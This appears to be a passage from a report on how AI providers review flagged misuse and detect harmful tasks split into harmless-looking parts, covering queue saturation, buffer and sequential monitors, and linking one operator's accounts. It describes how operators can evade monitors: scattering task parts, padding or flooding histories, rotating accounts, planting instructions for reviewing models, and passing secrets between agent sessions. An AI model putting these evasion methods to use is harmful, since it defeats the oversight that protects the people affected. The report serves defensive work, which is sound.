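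According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days to review, and better reports take longer. Assuming an average of eight hours for illustration, the 2025 load would have been about 28 hours a week. Ten reports a day for a week would require 560 hours, or 80 hours for each of seven people. Filtering out junk reports would not solve this, because most of the work now comes from reports that deserve attention.

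The Linux kernel's security list had similar trouble. Its reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over about two years, according to a comment by the developer Willy Tarreau reproduced in Willison (2026). Most were correct, and the list had to recruit more maintainers. Different people also began reporting the same bug, sometimes on the same day, because they were running similar tools. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", and Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him blaming "enormous duplication". Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had already fixed the bug.

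These cases show how quickly a small expert team can fall behind when reports take little effort to produce. They are a weaker guide to AI misuse, because people who report bugs want a human to read their work, and most operators behind AI misuse do not. A provider can also set its own detector to flag fewer cases, whereas curl can only change its rules or stop accepting reports.

The CyberTipline is closer in scale. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs it to collect reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, mostly from online companies, and pass them to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the others also concerned real crimes, so this ratio is not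 the CyberTipline's precision, but it shows how few cases in a queue may need review the same day.

More than a tenth of the companies' reports lacked enough information to determine where the offence had happened. Over 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services, which had found possible abuse material in training data, and contained nothing that could identify an offender or victim. An honest organisation can thus add 5% to a queue without giving investigators anything to act on. Reporting rules may encourage this. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", while a Meta executive blamed federal reporting law for the excess. A similar problem can develop inside an AI company if it rewards one team for flagging more misuse and leaves another team to review the flags.

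*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024), a Stanford study based on interviews with 66 people in technology companies, police forces, NCMEC and civil society, concluded that the volume of reports was only part of the problem. It illustrates this with an imagined detective's morning. Two reports each concern one old, familiar image. Such reports rarely lead anywhere, but occasionally the uploader is abusing a child, and the detective cannot tell from the reports which cases those are. The detective spends another half hour on a video from a suspect already referred to local police under an almost identical username, and fifteen minutes closing reports of three copies of a well-known meme.

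Once NCMEC's analysts have labelled an image, software recognises exact copies by their hash, a digital fingerprint. This saves staff a great deal of viewing, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. AI providers mostly lack this advantage. Anthropic can use the same technique for known abuse images, which produced 12,614 of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. The technique doesn't help when forty accounts each request a differently worded cover letter, because there is no known file to match.

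Corporate security desks are more like a provider's review queue in structure. Monitoring software raises alerts, intruders try to hide among them, and the analysts who work through them can retune the software. But these analysts usually know what normal activity looks like on their employer's machines, while a provider's reviewers have to judge the activity of strangers.

### Deciding which cases to read

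Raising the detector's threshold is the quickest way to shorten a queue. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the 1,000 harmful accounts and flags 0.03% of the honest ones. Flags fall to 3,600 a week, twenty reviewers can read them all, and precision rises to 17%, but the provider misses 200 more harmful accounts. These will be the ones with the weakest evidence against them, and decomposition and dilution tend to weaken the evidence against an account. Accounts in one campaign may also score alike, so a small increase in the threshold could miss the whole campaign. Raising the threshold automatically whenever the queue gets long is especially risky, because an operator could sacrifice some cheap accounts to fill the queue and do the important work just under the new threshold.

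Ranking cases by severity lets the team reach the worst ones quickly even when it can't read everything, but cases near the bottom may wait forever. curl adopted a version of this in October. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team would handle only high and critical flaws privately and send the rest to the public bug tracker, where anyone can help. Over the last few years, the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below "high". A team that closes reports unread might miss the rare serious one. Earlier in October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021, and the team brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix it.

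The curl ranking works because an expert can often judge a flaw's severity from a single report. Judging a split task is harder for a provider because each piece may look trivial. An operator can also push decoys to the top of the list by filling them with alarming language. To limit both problems, the provider can reserve some reviewing time for low-ranked cases, chosen by age or at random.

If the 60 reviewers in the illustration chose their cases entirely at random, they would read 73% of the 14,799 flags. They would leave about 1,080 of the new operator's 4,000 flagged accounts unread, along with a similar share of the other flags, including the most dangerous cases. Operators can't avoid random selection by looking harmless, but they can still benefit from running many accounts, because reviewers will miss some of them each week.

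Random sampling is more useful for finding out what is in the queue. Of 500 flags drawn at random from the 14,799, about 135 would belong to the new operator. Someone who read them together would have a good chance of noticing the resemblance, and three people can review 500 flags in less than a week. A sample can also test a plan to close cases unread. If reviewers examine 300 random cases and find no misuse, the true share of misuse is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size (the rule of three). A pile of 4,000 could still contain up to 40 harmful accounts. Whether the provider can accept this depends on whether the cases concern spam or biological weapons.

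Grouping flags before review saves the most work in a large campaign, as the illustration shows, and would have spared the kernel maintainers many of their duplicates. It requires engineering and retained data, and it misses accounts that share no detectable link. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong decision can affect thousands of accounts. This helps an operator who works through a reseller relay, because the relay's other customers may be innocent and a cautious reviewer will hesitate to ban them all. Reviewers can check a few randomly chosen members of each cluster before acting against the rest.

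### Using a language model for the first pass

A language model can read every flagged case, dismiss the obvious mistakes and pass the others to people. Continuing the illustration, suppose it dismisses 90% of false flags but also 10% of true ones. In an ordinary week, people receive 1,720 cases instead of 10,799, so ten reviewers are enough, and precision rises to 42%. With the extra 5,000 accounts, they receive 5,320 cases, which would take 30 reviewers, well within the capacity of a team of 60. However, the share of harmful accounts that reach a person falls from 80% to 72%, and the provider has to pay for the computing.

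The 90% figures are the weak point of this calculation. If the model relies on the same clues as the detector, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. Kath and colleagues describe research in which one model judged the same subtly abusive sentence harmful under one set of instructions and neutral under another. Some models consistently flagged too little, while others, including GPT-3.5, flagged too much. Those models are several generations old, and current ones are much more capable. But the research also found that people agreed only moderately about subtle abuse, so some of the inconsistency comes from the ambiguity of the question.

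curl provides a small, more recent example. In May 2026 the project received a report from Anthropic's Mythos model listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one, as Stenberg recounts on the blog that carries *ignore the slop*. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are far too few to give an error rate, and finding flaws in heavily tested code is a harder job than dismissing bad flags. Still, the people who checked the list learned little from the word "confirmed", and a reviewer who receives an AI's verdict needs to see the evidence behind it.

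Operators can exploit an automated reviewer in ways that don't work on a group of people. They can put instructions to the reviewing model in the text under review. They can also find one account history that passes and reproduce it across thousands of accounts, because every copy of the model reasons similarly, whereas human reviewers would probably disagree about some of them. The provider can treat everything in the record as untrusted data and vary the models it uses. It also needs people to examine a random sample of the cases the model dismissed, because otherwise it can't tell whether the 10% loss has become 50%.

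### What AI providers publish about review

Anthropic has published ban totals since 2024. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, then rose to 1.45 million and later to 11.4 million. If a person had spent ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts, an illustrative figure, the work would have occupied more than 2,400 reviewers for the full six months, not counting time spent on accounts that turned out to be innocent. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) confirms that the company uses classifiers built from Claude for both detection and enforcement.

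Appeals create a second queue. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would need about 85 reviewers. In the previous six months, there were 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, according to figures reproduced by the campaign site No AI Lockout. Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold, from 3% of appeals to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, decided appeals more generously, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as their location. Its transparency page doesn't give staff numbers, backlog or review times, which would help to explain the change.

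OpenAI publishes less about enforcement. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's methods and says that staff "may review flagged content". Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 but gives no totals for bans or appeals.

Better figures are most likely to come through European law. The Digital Services Act requires companies to report on their moderation, including their automated tools and staff. But Anthropic's report covers only some features of its Claude.ai service, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, the Sora video generator and a developer forum among the services covered, but not the API. Staffing figures from these reports could therefore leave out people who investigate much of the misuse relevant here. In August 2026 the European Commission placed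 ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier as a very large search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect this to have far-reaching effects, though many details depend on how the Commission supervises ChatGPT.

The published numbers also need careful reading because OpenAI counts each action separately, even when several concern the same piece of content. It includes warnings in its count of service suspensions. Its published response time is the median of the subcategory medians, not weighted by the number of reports. For example, if two small subcategories had medians of one hour and a third, with 90% of the reports, had a median of 200 hours, the published figure would be one hour.

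### Recognising saturation

The age of the oldest unread case shows more reliably than the average wait whether a team is falling behind, because a team can keep its average low by answering easy new cases first. The provider should measure this age separately for each severity level and each specialist queue. If the system automatically closes cases after, say, 30 days, the age can't exceed that limit however far behind the team is, so the provider also has to count the cases it closes unread.

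A team may clear its backlog by reading less of each case. To get through all 14,799 flags in the illustration, 60 reviewers would have to cut their average review time from ten minutes to about seven. At that pace, they might stop checking an account's earlier conversations, which is where they would find evidence of a split task. A fall in review time is therefore worth investigating unless the cases have become simpler or the tools have improved.

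The provider can also give the same case to two reviewers, without telling either, and track how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most flags are false. If two reviewers each called 7% of cases harmful at random, they would agree 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A falling kappa can mean that overloaded reviewers have started to guess, but a policy change or a new type of misuse can also lower it.

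If exhausted reviewers dismiss every case, they will agree with each other perfectly. The provider can detect this by mixing unmarked cases with known answers into the queue, including some accounts from past campaigns, and measuring how many of the harmful ones reviewers still recognise.

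## Detecting a harmful task split up within one account

Reviewers see only the accounts that a detector flags, and a filter that scores one request at a time will never flag some split tasks. Training the filter further doesn't solve this, because a fraudster's request for a cover letter can be identical to an honest applicant's.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who infers the answer to a forbidden question from several permitted answers. Most safety tests instead check whether an attacker can get the model to produce forbidden text, which a filter can look for. The paper measures the information leaked. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of p beforehand and p′ afterwards, the leak is p′ log(p′/p). A rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only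 0.02, because the attacker still has little idea of the answer.

Suppose a filter could guarantee that no single answer leaks more than ε. The paper proves that k answers, requested in separate conversations, leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, a limit of 0.02 per answer allows a hundred answers to leak 2 in total, as much as the rise from 10% to 90%. This is the maximum, and most sets of a hundred answers would leak nothing dangerous. To lower the maximum, a provider has to consider answers together or make ε very small. A second theorem shows that a small ε also limits what honest users can learn about neighbouring subjects. The theory doesn't tell a provider where to set ε, which would require knowing what each user already believes.

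The harmful part of a task may also never reach the provider. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a well-guarded frontier model can do the difficult but harmless parts of a task, while a weak model without safeguards does the easy but harmful ones. In tests that included hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the combination succeeded far more often than either model alone, sometimes by a factor of ten. An operator's complete history with one provider may therefore contain no harmful answer, and even a monitor with access to all of it has to recognise the task from its harmless parts.

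### Fifty questions that weak models get wrong

A test of how much splitting a task helps an attacker needs questions that a guarded model refuses and a weak model can't answer. Brown and colleagues started from a public multiple-choice set about hazardous knowledge and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its biology questions to be more dangerous. They kept a question if three strong, compliant models agreed on the answer, if Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and if two weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. The first filter cut 4,800 candidates to 4,042, the second to 1,227 and the third to 50. An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, so the starting number is uncertain. They relied on agreement between models instead of expert checking, so a few of the fifty answers may be wrong.

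The benchmark defines uplift as the weak model's success rate with the strong model's help minus its success rate alone. When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. Alone, the small model scores near chance, which is 25% if every question has four options, so the uplift is roughly 25 points. GPT-5's direct score of about 1% is not the baseline, and it was that low only because GPT-5 refused to answer.

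It also depends on what else the attacker has. With Llama-3.1-405B as the helper, GPT-5 raised the score from 34% to 71%, partly because Llama refused some questions itself. With Qwen2.5-72B, the score rose from 68% to 78%. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. Anyone can download these models, and newer ones are better, so GPT-5 would probably add little on these fifty questions today. Detection is still useful because current frontier models can help with harder tasks, but a provider should concentrate on tasks where its model adds something that a free one can't.

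Splitting was most useful against the models that refused most. It got GPT-5 to answer 51% of the questions, compared with 19% for the best of four jailbreak methods. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 78% when asked directly, so splitting could add little. The gains were also smaller on a set of fifteen cybersecurity questions, which models refused less often. A provider that improves its model's refusals can therefore expect a larger share of the remaining misuse to be split into subtasks.

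### A window and a buffer

The tuned version of Llama Guard reached an AUC of only 0.76 on the pieces of split questions, even though Brown and colleagues had trained it on a fifth of the test material and the same small model had written all the attacks. They then switched from judging requests to judging users, and tried two ways of recording what a user had asked.

The simpler method is a rolling window. The provider keeps the user's latest requests, as many as the classifier can read at once, and uses the classifier to judge whether together they suggest misuse. In the benchmark, the window holds about 30 requests of a thousand tokens each. This worked when at least one request in ten was harmful. But each new request pushes out the oldest, so an operator who sends enough ordinary requests between the harmful ones can keep the classifier from ever seeing two harmful ones together.

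The second defence replaces the latest requests with the most suspicious ones:

1. The tuned detector scores each request as it arrives.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are, and discards the rest.
3. A classifier reads these 30 in order, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

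When the small tuned classifier made the final judgement, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. When Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, made it, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at detecting a pattern across thirty. This suggests using a small specialised model to select requests and a more capable one to judge them.

Ordinary requests can push a harmful one out of this buffer by scoring higher, but not merely by being newer. With an AUC of 0.76, a random harmless request outscores a random harmful one 24% of the time. As the history grows, more harmless requests score high by chance and take up places in the buffer. The next table illustrates this for an operator who scatters four harmful requests at random through a longer history. It assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, spaced to give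 an AUC of 0.76.

| Requests in the history | Harmful ones in a window of the latest 30 | Harmful ones in a buffer of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The buffer does better at every length, but at 4,000 requests it usually contains none of the four. A better first-stage score would help more than a bigger buffer. If the score's AUC were 0.92, the buffer would retain an average of about 1.3 of the four even at 4,000 requests.

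Brown and colleagues also report precision when the detector catches 90% of the harmful cases. For the buffer, it is between 13% and 19%, or roughly four to seven wrong flags for each correct one. The same table has a column labelled as the false-positive rate, with values above 80%, but every entry equals one minus the precision. The column therefore gives the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of harmless users who are flagged.

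These precision figures hardly change as the harmful share falls from one request in ten to one in 4,000. The paper counts this as a strength of the buffer, but the steady precision might be little more than the share of "harmful" users in the test. In the main test, no user had more than 400 requests. If the same was true here, then at one in 4,000 most of the "harmful" users would have sent nothing harmful, and no detector could have picked them out.

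### Reading the task as it grows

Chen, Joshi and colleagues are much more optimistic in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. Each time the user sends another part of a task, it rereads everything so far and judges the parts together. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, their dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The monitor stopped 93%, more than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini, while reducing cost by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when the attacker inserted random unrelated tasks, and they call the defence "surprisingly easy".

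This result seems to conflict with the benchmark by Brown and colleagues because the buffer test is harder. In DecomposedHarm, all the parts of a task are in one context, so the monitor needs no separate memory and nobody has to choose what to keep. In the buffer test, the parts may be scattered across hundreds of requests from different sessions. A provider can expect results like the 93% when an operator works through a task in one sitting, and closer to an AUC of 0.86 when the operator spreads it over weeks.

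*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) identifies another weakness in the 93% figure. DecomposedHarm gives credit for any flag raised at or before the part that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged the first message of a harmful task would get full credit.

### Flags that come in time

Pramod and colleagues instead count a flag only if it falls inside a "harm window". The window opens when the AI agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. In their example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes on the stolen passwords at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

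They also allow each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, so that it can't do well by flagging everything, and measure how many harmful ones it catches within that limit. They turned 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, and 583 harmless counterparts, into full conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Google's Gemma 4, a small open model, wrote the agent's side and simulated the tools. Gemma 4 is also the monitor in the results below.

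| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step extracts | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages, with a basic prompt from Chen, Joshi and colleagues | 94% | 14% |

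The middle column shows the sequential monitor succeeding again with a newer model. The last column looks much worse, almost entirely because flags arrive too early. This is partly an effect of the scoring, which gives no credit to a monitor that flags a harmful request immediately, one message before the agent commits to it. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of the five rechecked monitors by 14 to 27 points.

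Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the provider does with it. If the system automatically blocks the conversation, the provider cuts someone off before the agent has done anything wrong, on evidence that would be hard to defend in an appeal. If the flag puts the account in a review queue, an early flag is usually better than a late one, provided the reviewer also sees what happened next. In the phishing example, a flag at message 14 is too early by the definition of the window, but most providers would still want it.

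The monitors also reacted to what people asked for, even when the agent refused. In a separate test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues treat such flags as false alarms. A provider might want to keep some of them, since repeated refused attempts are evidence of intent, but it shouldn't treat them as urgently as a harmful task in progress.

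The exact percentages are uncertain. Language models labelled the message where each window opens, and when a second model relabelled 40 conversations, it chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. Each monitor's threshold was also chosen using the same data on which the monitor was scored. When thresholds were chosen on separate data, the share of flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

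A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for monitoring every customer. In the illustration with 10 million accounts, where a 0.1% rate needed 60 reviewers, a 10% rate would produce about a million false flags a week and need more than 5,500. Monitors like these make more sense as a second step, for accounts that another method has already flagged.

### What newer tests repeat

Much of this evidence comes from models that were current in 2025 or earlier. Brown and colleagues attacked GPT-5 and older models and built their defences from Llama 3 classifiers, while the sequential monitor's main results involve GPT-4o and o3-mini. The attack has since worked on newer models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful office and software tasks such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. Seven agents received each task first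 whole and then in parts, with their conversation history cleared between parts. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17% of the split ones, even though a split task counted as refused if the agent refused any part of it.

The six agents fully completed at most 3% of the tasks given whole and 43 to 68% of the split ones. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake with the software. As a control, the researchers tried a small Llama model with its safety training removed. It didn't refuse any tasks but failed to complete any, so compliance alone wasn't enough to do them.

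DecompBench shows that a filter checking one request at a time sees little evidence of harm when a task is split up, though it doesn't test a defence. Three small guard models, given one part at a time, classified about 97% of the parts as harmless, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. The average task had six parts, so if flags were independent, about 17% of tasks would trigger at least one. That could be a useful first signal, but only if the filters flag ordinary office work much less often, which the study did not measure.

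Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found a less uniform pattern with nine models and two harmful goals. Average success rose from 19% with the whole task in one prompt to 26% when it was split over several turns of a conversation and 37% over separate sessions. Splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied almost nothing useful in any format, although it completed many of the DecompBench tasks, possibly because DecompBench hides the harm in routine database and file operations. The goals in this study, phishing and an incendiary weapon, may be easier to recognise from their parts. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that resists splitting in one area will resist it in another.

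### History lost between sessions and tools

Isak and Dressman also compared three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 user histories. The first judged each session separately and caught 44.6% of the attacks. The second, close in design to the buffer of Brown and colleagues, kept the 20 messages across all of a user's sessions that most resembled descriptions of known attacks. It caught 72.0%. This is the closest result to a replication of the buffer finding with a newer model, and it supports the basic idea.

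The third detector, Magnet, tracks the attack components a user has obtained and stores no messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components the user now has. Later sessions can add marks but not remove them, and the system flags the user once the marked components cover enough of any one attack. Magnet caught 75.0% of the harmful histories. If half the histories were harmful, its lead over the buffer is about five cases, which could be chance.

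Magnet's advantage was clearer when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one suspicious session. With 25 copies, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up its 20 places. Magnet's recall fell only from 73% to 66%, because repeating a component already on its list adds nothing. A provider that prefers a buffer could get some of the same protection by storing near-identical messages only once. But Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken into components, while a capable model reading from a buffer might recognise an unfamiliar attack.

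All three detectors had a precision of about 95%, but the test set had a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. If half the histories in it were harmful, Magnet's figures imply a false-positive rate of around 3.6%. At an illustrative base rate of 0.1%, the same detector would have a precision of about 2%.

Keeping everything and having a long-context model read it may not be enough to detect a split-up task. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three detectors. One judged each session separately, another read the full log in chronological order, and a third read a buffer of the 50 most suspicious fragments. On the harder half of the test, in which no single session looked suspicious, the first two lost about half of the recall they had on the easier half. Only the third detector's recall held up. The full log fit in the model's context, so missing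 text doesn't explain the loss. The test is small, with 54 scenarios in each half and one family of models, and Azarafrooz works for a company, Intrinsec AI. But Pramod and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies with similar findings. In one, showing monitors more history didn't by itself help them catch an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. In the other, monitors often did better when they saw less.

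Even a complete record of conversations may not show how two steps are connected. Azarafrooz describes how an agent can read a secret from a settings file in one session, put it into a neutral-sounding summary in another and send the summary outside the company in a third. The secret passes between sessions through a file or database, and nothing attached to the summary shows where its contents came from. The third session on its own looks like someone sending a weekly report. To catch this, the system that runs the agent has to label data from protected sources and keep the label attached whenever the agent copies or rewrites the data. A model provider can do this for tools it hosts, but it depends on the customer to do it for tools on the customer's machines.

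### What to store, for how long, and when to look closer

A provider can store full conversations, a buffer of suspicious requests, or a list of the attack components each account has requested. Thirty requests of a thousand tokens take roughly 120 kilobytes, so buffers for 10 million accounts would fit on a single large disk. A component list is smaller still and reveals less about the user, which might make it acceptable to some customers who refuse to let a provider keep their text. But with only a list, a reviewer can't check an entry against the text that led to it, and the provider can't rescore old requests after improving its detector. A reasonable compromise is to keep the list for every account and the underlying text only for accounts that have collected several components of the same attack.

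Keeping records longer catches slower operators. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, the period Anthropic chose for its most advanced models, an operator who sends one part every three weeks will never have more than two parts on record. But if the provider keeps a component list forever, harmless users will gradually fill it too. Suppose an attack has four components and a harmless user has a 2% chance each month of acquiring each one for ordinary reasons. After a year, 0.2% of harmless users have all four, and after three years, 7% do. Entries therefore need to expire even if privacy is not a concern, though the provider can keep them longer for biological weapons than for spam. Accounts that many people share, such as a company's, accumulate components fastest and need a higher threshold or separate lists for each end user.

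The more expensive check, usually a large model that reads the stored history, costs too much to run after every request, so many providers would begin with a cheap detector that is always on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages in cyber tasks, compared with 72.7% for a large model reading the text. It used one extra graphics processor and reduced the serving system's output by only 0.6%. However, it follows one conversation at a time, so it can't connect parts of a task split across sessions.

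It is better to run the large model whenever a new request enters the buffer's top 30 than to wait for the lightweight detector to raise an alarm, because waiting means the model can never catch a task whose parts all look harmless to that detector. If scores arrive in random order, the nth request has a 30/n chance of entering, so a user with 4,000 requests would trigger about 176 checks instead of 4,000. Azarafrooz adds that the buffer should keep its entries in a stable order, because a language model can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a text. Sorting by suspicion, as Brown and colleagues do, lets the model reuse less of this computation each time a new request goes in near the top.

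A second trigger is the action the agent is about to take. Sending data outside, moving money and deleting records are hard to undo, so a short delay for a check harms the user less than a late flag would harm the victim. For work that only produces text, the check can run afterwards and send its result to the review queue. Both checks rely on one account's history, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach fails against an operator who rotates accounts that the provider can't link.

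## Finding accounts that work for the same operator

An operator who opens accounts in bulk leaves records of how they were paid for, where they connected from and when they were created. Providers keep such records for billing and security even when they don't keep conversations. Anthropic found that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if one system were distributing work among them. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as a group because they were of several types and reached Claude by several routes.

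A link is useful to the extent that unrelated accounts rarely share it.

| Link | Stronger evidence when | Innocent reasons for sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One card pays for many accounts under different names | Families, employers, theft of an honest customer's card |
| Network address | Few other accounts use the address, and the match recurs | Households, universities, mobile networks |
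| Device | Many accounts sign up on one device | Library and school computers |
| Sign-up time | Accounts created seconds apart also have similar details | A class or a company's staff joining together |
| Synchronised activity | Accounts start and stop together for weeks | Scheduled jobs, shared deadlines |

A stolen card links the operator's accounts to one another but also to the victim's own account, so a provider that bans everyone who used the card will ban the victim too.

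Social networks and payment companies have used these links for years. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that WeChat, China's largest social network, ran daily on its new accounts. The system linked pairs of accounts with synchronised or abnormal sign-up details. Fake accounts had many such links to one another, while genuine users had few or none. The system flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team judged more than 96% of the flags correct.

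That precision is high in large part because at least 38% of the new accounts were fake. The figures imply a false-positive rate of at least 2.6%. If only 1% of an AI provider's new accounts were fake (an illustrative figure), the same detector's precision would be at most 28%.

Timing after sign-up can also help. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) reports that malicious accounts at the payment service Alipay shared devices and were active in short bursts, while ordinary new accounts spread their activity over the days after sign-up.

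### From links to account clusters

In an account graph, each account is a point, and a line joins any two accounts that share a card, device or address. The simplest way to find clusters is to take the graph's connected components, which group accounts together if any chain of lines connects them. If A and B share a card, and B and C share a device, all three form a cluster even though A and C share nothing.

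Wu and Chen (2021) explain how to build such a graph in *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud*. Links can be explicit, such as one account inviting another, or implicit, such as two accounts using the same network address within a set period. The system finds the graph's connected components, calculates statistics for each and flags those with unusual values.

Wu and Chen use the example of a company that paid users to invite friends. They measured the longest chain of invitations in each component, the number of accounts per device, the share of accounts that passed their rewards to someone else, and how evenly the accounts split the inviting. Most genuine users invite nobody and a few invite many, but a program designed to earn the most reward from a fixed number of accounts gives each the same number of invitations. An AI provider could look for the same evenness in how accounts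 divide up requests, since a family or a class would rarely divide them equally.

Simple counts on single devices and reward recipients flagged 5,718 accounts in this example. Adding the component statistics raised the total to 33,346. Wu works for the company that sells the graph database, and another company's risk scores served as the correct answers, so these numbers support the method less strongly than its logic does.

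### How one weak link joins thousands of people

Suppose a provider links any two accounts that use the same network address on the same day. A university puts 5,000 students behind one address, which creates about 12.5 million links. An operator with 40 linked accounts logs into one of them from the university library. All 40 now belong to a cluster of 5,040 accounts, more than 99% of which belong to innocent people. If some of the students also use a café's network, the café's other customers join the cluster too.

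Even very rare mistakes can have this effect, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If a rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in 20 million, each account has half a false link on average. In a random graph, the average account is then in a cluster of two. If the rule makes three times as many mistakes, a single cluster contains 58% of all accounts. This large cluster starts to form abruptly when the average account has one false link. Real mistakes are less random, but a provider should still track the size of its largest cluster, because a sudden jump usually means a linking rule has failed.

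*One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that internet companies ran short of addresses and now often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one, usually without the customers knowing. The practice is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, which received fewer addresses in the internet's early years. Giotsas and Fayed work at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. They found that these websites rate limited shared addresses three times as often as others, although bots made up a smaller average share of the traffic from shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). An AI provider that treats a shared address as strong evidence that accounts have the same operator is therefore likely to ban more innocent people in poorer countries.

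*Digital Contact Tracing Using IP Colocation* (2020) describes a more careful way to link devices through network addresses. The method links devices seen at the same address during each short period, ignoring any address that too many devices use. It adds up the links for each pair over many periods and drops pairs with a low total. Finally, it uses community detection to find groups with many links inside and few links out, and removes the links between groups. In the university example, the first step would ignore the university's address. If it didn't, community detection could still separate the 40 accounts from the students, provided the accounts had stronger links to each other than to the students.

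If a provider ignores every busy address, operators can use those addresses to avoid detection. It's usually better to give a busy address little weight than none, and to require a second kind of link before treating two accounts as related. Cloudflare's classifier distinguishes addresses that internet companies share among their customers from those of VPNs and proxies (services that hide where a user is connecting from) with an overall accuracy of 98%. Most of its errors mistake VPN and proxy addresses for shared customer addresses, so a provider that used it would sometimes discount a real link between an operator's accounts.

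### Links from content

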